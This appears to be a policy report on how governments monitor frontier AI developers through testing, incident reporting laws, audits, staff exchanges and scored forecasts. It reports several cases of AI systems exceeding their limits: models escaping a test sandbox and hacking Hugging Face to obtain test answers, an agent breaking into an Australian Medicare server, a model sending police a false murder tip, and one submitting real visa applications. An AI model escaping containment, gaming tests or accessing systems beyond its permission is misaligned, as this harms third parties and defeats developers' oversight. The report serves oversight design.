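Allied governments might also find a civilian agency easier to work with than the NSA. Rasser would have countries start by recognising one another's security evaluations, through an existing network of ten governments that CAISI belongs to, and set common test standards later. Britain would be the obvious first partner, since UK AISI has more money and a longer public record than CAISI. If an American agency accepted UK AISI's results, it could avoid repeating some tests, and each body could check the other's work for mistakes.

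The proposal covers models that a company plans to release. It would not cover systems used only inside the company, because the 30-day period before release would never begin. Congress could instead tie a review to the start of internal use or to a measured level of ability, but the agency would still have to find out that the model existed.

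## Reporting duties, incident notices and audits

Government testers usually see a model only if the company plans to release it and agrees to hand it over. For the rest of the company's work, including models it keeps for itself, officials depend mostly on what the company writes to them. A government can require regular reports on risks and safeguards, or a notice whenever something goes wrong. It can also require an outside auditor to check whether the company's account is true.

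### Who has to report what

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first broad American attempt to require such reports. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4's training used about five times that many. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. Because the duty began with training, the government would have known of a model long before its release. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

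California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since filled part of the gap, and the EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer their models in Europe. A company can show that it complies with the EU law by following a code of practice, which contains most of the deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code requires a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

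| | Order 14110 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies training models above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of such models, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers of such models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Regular reports | Training plans, security, test results | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Safety framework, release reports | Safety framework, a report on each model |
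| Incident notice | None | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
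| December 2026 | Revoked | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Internal use | Covered from training onwards | Covered | Covered, at least for incidents | Doubtful |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that it defines a reportable incident exactly as California and New York do. The law probably does not bind anyone yet, because Illinois laws that pass in the spring ordinarily take effect the following January.

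SB 53 gives officials the most information about what happens inside a company. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. This should cover a system like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never planned to sell. But the developer decides how to assess the risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report their risk assessments but sets no minimum requirements for those assessments, companies have a reason to make them less thorough or skip them. They also find it confusing that some state laws restrict what a state may share from these reports, since it is usually the federal government that has to act on a national security risk.

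European law is less clear about internal use. Most duties apply once a company has placed a model on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exclusion might or might not cover a model that writes code for the company's next product.

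### What counts as an incident

The three state laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

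Arnold and Llerena apply this definition to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. It is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply used every means they had to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply. A materially higher risk of catastrophe is the hardest part to establish, because the damage was small.

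OpenAI may therefore have had no legal duty to report the first known cyberattack by unreleased models acting on their own. It described the incident voluntarily, five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Even where the state laws apply, they require little more than the date and a short summary.

The definition also depends on facts that a company often can't establish until someone has investigated, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has risen, yet the report is supposed to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report anything likely to change the government's view of the risks, such as an unexpected ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of the safeguards. Most reports could be brief and periodic, with full details only for the worst cases.

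A broader definition would need careful drafting. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points to a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of an incident that a company must report was still not settled.

### Bills in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), the act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish transparency reports and accept independent verification. It would also protect whistleblowers and override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. Khan adds that the draft includes incident reporting. The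 act was still a draft at the end of August, and Congress had not enacted it by early December.

The three-year override could backfire if Congress suspends the state laws before the federal system is ready, because SB 53 would stop applying with nothing to replace it. Khan raises this problem in her analysis of a similar plan from OpenAI. OpenAI's plan has another gap, since it covers critical incidents "involving deployed models". Read strictly, that phrase would exclude anything a model did while only its developer was using it, including the Hugging Face break-in.

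Several narrower bills deal with incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company that shut down a model or cut off a risky user to report it to the Department of Homeland Security (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to improve the tracking of AI incidents.

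### The Medicare breach as a test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

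| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
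| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable (AsiaOne, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

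The next table shows whether any of the laws or bills would have required an earlier notice had it been in force. It counts each deadline from 12 August, when OpenAI certainly knew.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Latest date for a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | No, it had no incident notices | None |
| SB 53, California | Probably not: no injury, and no clear deception of OpenAI | 27 August |
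| RAISE Act, New York | Probably not, for the same reasons | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, as a security breach | 19 August |

The European code comes closest among the rules now in force. It sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach wasn't serious, because the data were not very sensitive, or that an internal agent was not on the European market. SB 315 uses the same definition as the other state laws, so it probably would not have applied either.

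None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The notice would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York, Brussels or Washington, who would have had to pass it on. The AI Act allows European officials to share confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Without such an agreement, Australia might have waited just as long.

A stricter deadline would also have done little about the longest delay. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and about 29 more to report it. New York's 72-hour limit would still have allowed a notice as late as day 57, because it runs from discovery. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. A duty to monitor agents as they work might therefore have shortened the delay more than any reporting deadline, and it would have given OpenAI a chance to stop the agent.

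The same thing happened at Anthropic. In July, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

Government agencies can also be slow to report incidents. An audit of Services Australia found that it had reported 71% of its own notifiable data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after becoming aware of them (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). OpenAI was faster, at 29 days. Australia plans a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. To be useful in a case like OpenAI's, the law would need to set a deadline for companies and name an office that receives notices at all hours.

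### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, five days after Albanese's announcement, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord covers present models as well as hypothetical ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four commitments. These commitments had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on.

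| Commitment | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; preventing unintended access to other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
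| External auditor | Independently assessing whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Overseeing the teams and receiving their reports and the auditor's | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord applies during training, so it covers models that a company never releases. However, the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four commitments gives the government a copy of the audit report. The auditors have no deadline, and the only sanction is public embarrassment. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

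The government's tone changed within two weeks. In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and added that this was "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

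That statement would have covered the Medicare breach from the day OpenAI discovered it. The task force also told Anthropic to be open with "the entities involved", which goes further than the state laws, but it named no penalty or enforcement mechanism. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. A week later the task force held its first formal meeting, where it did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

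At that meeting the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Companies may hesitate to be frank with him because he wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance the next day. Hoefer explains its central term, "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and so defeats the rules or safeguards that its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into it, it is an ordinary security problem instead. The guidance also covers near-misses and recommends logs that nobody can quietly alter, an analysis of the causes and better controls before the system runs again.

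This is a much better trigger than the one in the state laws, because it doesn't depend on injuries or on proving deception. The visa applications fit it well. The Medicare breach is a less certain fit, because the agent defeated an Australian agency's security, and the breach would count only if the agent also broke limits that OpenAI had set.

Anthropic separately promised the government that it would report malicious activity and quickly share information about jailbreaks, in order to get the export controls on Fable 5 lifted in June. Spencer Fane notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Losing a flagship product would hurt the company far more than California's $1 million fine. But only Anthropic made these promises, and the department set no criteria for deciding whether Anthropic had broken them.

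### What an auditor could see

A report contains only what a company has noticed, judged worth reporting and chosen to write down, so an official who receives three incident reports can't tell whether there were three incidents or thirty. An auditor inside the company could read the logs, question engineers, examine models in internal use and compare the company's account with the original records.

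Reading logs would not be enough, because a random sample would probably miss rare incidents. Suppose a company's agents complete a billion runs in a year and 20 of those runs involve a break-in. An auditor who checked a million runs at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one of the 20 (1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸)^1,000,000).

Testing the company's monitoring would be more useful. The auditor could plant 100 simulated break-ins among the logs and count how many the monitoring flags. If it flags 40, and the company has reported 20 real incidents, the true number is probably closer to 50 (20 ÷ 0.4). This is a rough estimate, because the planted cases might be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but an official with only the 20 reports couldn't make any estimate. Repeating the exercise every few months would also show whether the monitoring keeps up as the models improve.

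Audits help officials only if officials get the results. Under the accord, a board could learn that its company's monitoring misses 60% of break-ins without the government finding out. Companies could fix this without a new law by sending the task force each audit's main findings.

Khan objects that companies hire and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Rotating auditors or having someone else select them would help. She also doubts there are enough qualified auditors, and the accord gave six companies three months to find one each. She suggests that government staff could do the assessments themselves, since the country has only about five frontier developers. These staff would be independent of the companies and closer to the classified evidence.

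### Objections to reporting

Companies worry most about trade secrets, since a detailed report might reveal to competitors how a developer trains its models or divides its computing power. That risk justifies keeping some reports confidential, but it is a weak reason not to report at all. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, for example, described the flaw and what the agent had read without explaining anything about the model's design. Published reports are more difficult, because a company that decides what to leave out can hide nearly anything by calling it a trade secret. Khan proposes that companies give a regulator the full version, so that someone outside the company can check the redactions.

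Leaks are a more serious risk. A government file describing how models escaped from their test environments, and which software flaws they used, would be valuable to spies and criminals. Each new reporting law adds another office that holds part of that file, and a state emergency agency is unlikely to have the NSA's defences. One answer is to warn the victim quickly and report most technical details only after someone has fixed the flaw. Too much secrecy, however, would limit outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in because they could discuss it in public.

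A frank report can also put a company at legal risk because, as Hoefer notes, it shows prosecutors and plaintiffs exactly what the company knew and when. Australia's inquiry is considering whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, which would have been less likely if the company had kept quiet. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA have usually escaped penalties from the aviation regulator. Similar protection could work for near-misses at AI companies, but it should not extend to companies that hide an incident or recklessly cause serious harm.

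Officials could also receive more reports than they can read. Suppose one company's agents stray outside their limits 100,000 times in a year, and three of those cases end in real hacks. If the company reported every case and one official spent ten minutes on each, reading them all would take roughly nine years of full-time work. A sensible rule would require individual reports on the hacks and a statistical summary of the rest. Officials would still need enough technical knowledge to notice if the company had included a hack in the summary instead of reporting it individually.

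The hardest objection to answer is that companies choose their own measures. Under the accord, each company commits to "minimum internal standards", but the four commitments do not specify what those standards must contain. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and then penalises it for breaking that framework, so the company that promises least is the least likely to be fined. An audit against such a framework has the same flaw, because a company could pass every year with controls that a competitor would consider inadequate.

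Every company could report a few basic figures in the same form: the share of agent runs it monitors, the share of planted break-ins it catches, and the number of days it takes to discover an incident and to tell the victim. For the Medicare breach, OpenAI's figures were 54 days to discover it and about 29 days to tell the victim. If every developer had to supply such figures, officials could compare companies without knowing how their models work. The usual argument against setting better standards now is that nobody outside the companies knows enough to write them, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. That may be true of the controls themselves, but it is less convincing for these figures.

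## Shared staff and joint forecasts

Test results, incident notices and audits help only if someone in government can interpret them. Much of the knowledge this requires, such as which benchmark scores engineers take seriously or how often a promising training run fails, comes from experience. Governments can acquire it by hiring or borrowing developers' staff, or by sending officials to work beside them. All three arrangements create conflicts of interest, because people who know a company well often have money, friends or future jobs there.

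| Channel | What people learn | Main direction | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineers in an agency | How to use a model and where it fails | Company to government | Limits on their role and access |
| Company staff with security clearances | Intelligence about rivals and spies | Government to company | Secrecy law |
| Officials placed in a company | How models behave before release | Company to government | Short postings, limits on later jobs |
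| Recruits on temporary contracts | Engineering methods, then how agencies work | Both | No part in decisions that affect their own finances |

### Engineers and officials on loan

In June, Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos. Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian summary of the *Financial Times* story behind these accounts, adds that it was unclear whether the engineers or the model took part in hacking operations.

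Such engineers can show analysts how to divide a task into steps for the model and which of its answers to distrust. They might also see how the model performs against real targets, which public benchmarks can't measure, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling most of their colleagues.

The NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so Anthropic has had staff inside the agency that rules on its products. A competitor could reasonably worry about their influence. But these staff know where the model is likely to fail, so rather than keep them out of testing altogether, it would be better to let them explain the model to the testers in writing and give them no part in the decision.

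An agency that borrows a company's engineers still needs access to the model. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by 24 June, after the White House imposed limits.

Security clearances let knowledge pass from government to developers. A cleared employee can read the kind of secret material on China that the CIA has begun sharing with developers, but can't pass it to colleagues who lack a clearance, including the many foreign researchers who can't get one. If the employee recommends stricter security and can't say why, managers have to take the advice on trust. A company without cleared staff gets no such advice, which could put a small developer at a disadvantage.

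Officials who worked inside a developer would learn the most about things governments lack information on, such as what unreleased models can do and how worried the staff are. There are precedents in other fields. In the 1990s the Pentagon began sending selected officers to work in companies for about a year. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Seven years would be far too long in AI, where an official might start hoping for a job offer within months. Posting officials in pairs for short periods, and banning them from joining the host company for a year or two afterwards, would reduce that risk.

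### Recruits with shares in their old employer

About 322,000 federal employees, including technologists, left the government between January and November 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). In December 2025 the administration launched the US Tech Force to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year jobs, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). By mid-November 2026 about 500 engineers had started work, according to Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026).

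The US Tech Force mainly recruits software engineers and data scientists early in their careers. Companies also lend it managers, who take a leave of absence and can return to their old jobs. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) lists Meta and xAI, which both train large models, among the first partners. OPM, the federal personnel office that runs the programme, says partners also help former recruits find private-sector jobs. Those recruits will return to industry knowing how agencies buy and use software.

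The armed forces have their own schemes for recruiting technologists. The Pentagon plans to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, automation and data systems through its War Force programme (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The Navy Reserve is looking for commercial technology experts for its innovation unit (Jamison, 2026, *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts*). In 2025 the army swore in four technology executives, including OpenAI's product chief and Meta's technology chief, as part-time lieutenant colonels.

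These schemes should improve government software, but the number of recruits is a poor measure of how well officials understand frontier AI, because a good database engineer may know no more about training a large model than a well-read official.

Low federal pay makes company shares a sensitive issue. Employees who leave a technology company typically lose any shares they haven't yet earned the right to keep. MeriTalk reports that the Justice Department has concluded that recruits may sometimes keep such shares while in government, because ethics laws shouldn't create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to hiring qualified people. The programme's head, Scott Kupor, has also said that managers on leave don't have to sell their stock, according to FedScoop.

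But the Justice Department's opinion dealt with a law on outside pay, and Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) notes that other conflicts remain. Suppose a manager on leave has $2 million of unvested shares in a developer. A government decision that cut the shares' value by 10% would cost the manager $200,000, about a year's salary at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

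Federal law already bars government employees from taking part in decisions that would directly affect their finances. Kupor has also promised that the Tech Force won't put former company employees in a position to make purchasing decisions (Fortune, 2026). That promise would not stop a recruit from testing a model or helping to write a safety standard, and either could affect a developer's value as much as a contract. Keeping recruits away from their own employer's models wouldn't be enough, because a harsh report on a competitor could raise the value of their shares in that employer. For the few jobs that involve judging frontier models, it would be safer to have recruits give up their shares and to pay them for the loss.

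Former employees without shares can still face suspicion. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lost the job within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said it had decided to go in another direction. According to a *Washington Post* account cited by MeriTalk, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within about three months, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

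If the *Post* is right, the administration rejected a former Anthropic employee while letting people with current ties to other companies work in government. Britain, by contrast, hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research at UK AISI. Anyone qualified to run such a body has probably worked for a developer or wanted to. A rule about shares and future jobs can deal with conflicts of interest, but a ban on hiring anyone who has worked for a developer would leave very few candidates.

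### Joint assessments

Staff exchanges help the agencies and companies that take part. A written assessment can reach the rest of the government, but how much officials should rely on it depends partly on who writes it.

The president's AI task force commissioned a report on AI risk in October 2026 from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will cover hacking and the protection of essential services, biological threats and other technology that can do both good and harm, and "model control and accountability". According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force had just adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to answer difficult questions about how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days began with the meeting on 15 October, they will end on 12 February 2027.

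They also have an unusually large stake in the answer. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle, among others. Scientific American counts one university researcher and at least nine billionaires among the first 13 members. The council can have up to 24 members, so the president could still add independent scientists.

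Company heads know things about AI that professors don't, and a report without them would be weaker. But in September, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord on controlling models, so their leaders would be advising on their own obligations. None of the first 13 council members came from OpenAI or Anthropic, although those companies' models lead many rankings. The report would be more convincing if people without such conflicts of interest wrote the section on model control and the council members only commented on it.

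The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. But it relies mainly on published research, so it can't describe most internal models or secret intelligence. It came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos, so its account of hacking was soon out of date.

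Smaller reviews can be faster. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recently ran a "rapid expert consultation" on AI and cybersecurity (Kearney, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, 2026). Another approach is to bring AI and national security experts into one organisation. In June the Center for AI Safety founded the Frontier Security Institute as a "translation layer" between frontier AI and national security agencies. The institute's leader is a navy veteran who advised the defense secretary on Chinese technology, and the center's new president was an early employee of xAI (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). Officials should bear in mind that the center campaigns on AI risk.

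All of these describe AI at one moment, but officials also need to know what developers expect next. Bailey wants agencies to collaborate continuously with developers to gain "genuine visibility into what is coming" in both the near and more distant future. A quarterly briefing could cover the abilities a company expects within a year, how confident it is and what evidence would change its forecast. In return, officials could explain which abilities worry them, so that companies would be less likely to discover those concerns through a sudden restriction.

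Such briefings would be commercially sensitive. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and someone who knew in advance about a much better model could make a lot of money by trading them. A 2012 law bars federal employees from trading on such information, but an agency would still need to keep the audience small and record who attended.

### What three hours of discussion changed

Officials and developers could also meet and argue, but the 2025 workshop on the chance of a government-led project suggests that this might achieve little. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that after three hours of structured discussion, the 11 participants' final estimates were very close to their initial ones. The initial estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in the final ones (an R² of 0.9). R² would not reflect a shift that everyone shared, such as all 11 raising their estimates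 by 20 points, but the changes were also fairly small on average.

Participants didn't become more certain either. The average width of their 90% intervals went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points. The two people with the lowest final estimates became less certain. One's interval widened from 2–16% to 0–35%, and the other's from 0–25% to 1–40%. Discussion may therefore make people more aware of what they don't know even when it hardly changes their best guess.

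The workshop's participants may have kept their estimates because they learned little that was new to them, not because they were stubborn. They saw data on past technologies and one another's reasons, but no unreleased models or secret intelligence. Someone who has already considered an argument has no reason to change an estimate on hearing it again. Officials and developers who only repeat their views to each other will probably still disagree about as much afterward. They might do better than the workshop if each side brought evidence that the other hadn't seen.

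The result is weak evidence because the study had only 11 participants. By a standard calculation, an R² of 0.9 in a sample that small is compatible with a true value from about 0.66 to 0.97. The participants were also volunteers answering a question about politics in a single session, and no comparison group received new evidence instead of discussion. The best reason to take the result seriously is that experts and forecasters also mostly failed to converge in a much larger 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival.

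### A joint forecast with a score

A joint forecasting exercise could show who was right even if nobody changed their mind. Both sides would need to agree on one definition, one dated question and one test. For example, they could ask whether any AI model starting from outside the network in UK AISI's next hacking range will take it over by 30 June 2027. "Take over" would mean reaching a named target without human help in at least five of ten runs. UK AISI would run the test with safeguards off, and a panel chosen in advance would settle disputes.

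Each person would first privately write down a probability and their reasons for it. The developer would then show results from its internal models, the officials would share what intelligence they could, and everyone would forecast again. Comparing the two rounds would show how much the new evidence changed the forecasts.

After the deadline, the organisers would calculate each person's Brier score:

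score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose an official says 20% and a developer says 70%.

| Outcome | Official (20%) | Developer (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| It does not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

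If the event happens, the developer clearly wins the round, but may have been lucky. If the true chance was 30%, the official's forecast was better, with an expected score of 0.22 against the developer's 0.37. The developer would still win 30% of single rounds, but would have the better total over 20 independent questions of the same kind only about 5% of the time. Real questions about AI are rarely independent, because one breakthrough can settle several at once, so a useful record would need varied questions over several years.

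Repeated scoring also shows how each side tends to err. Of 20 events that a developer gives a 70% chance, about 14 should happen. If only eight do, officials can reasonably discount the developer's next 70% forecast. If half of the events that officials give a 20% chance happen, the officials are expecting progress too late. Developers might prove better at predicting test results and officials at predicting employment, in which case each could learn when to defer to the other.

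The Brier score rewards honesty, but only weakly. An official who believes the chance is 20% expects a score of 0.16 for saying so and 0.20 for claiming 40%. Someone who wanted a larger budget might accept the worse score, and a developer might accept it to understate a danger and avoid regulation. Publishing each side's record would discourage this, since a habit of exaggerating or understating would show up over time.

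Either side could also influence the result. A developer could withhold its model until after the deadline if it had forecast a low chance, or train a model on the test if it had forecast a high one. Officials could restrict a model before anyone tested it, or classify an embarrassing result. It would help if the questions covered any developer's models, the tasks were kept secret and an outside body published the scores. That body should choose the questions and require both sides to answer all of them, because a forecaster could otherwise get an excellent average score by choosing events that almost certainly won't happen.

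A forecast can also change events without any cheating. If a developer warns of a 70% chance that an AI model will shut down a power grid, and officials prevent the shutdown by fixing the grid's software, the developer would get a poor score of 0.49 for a valuable warning. The scored questions should therefore cover what models can do in a test and leave out disasters that a good forecast might help prevent.
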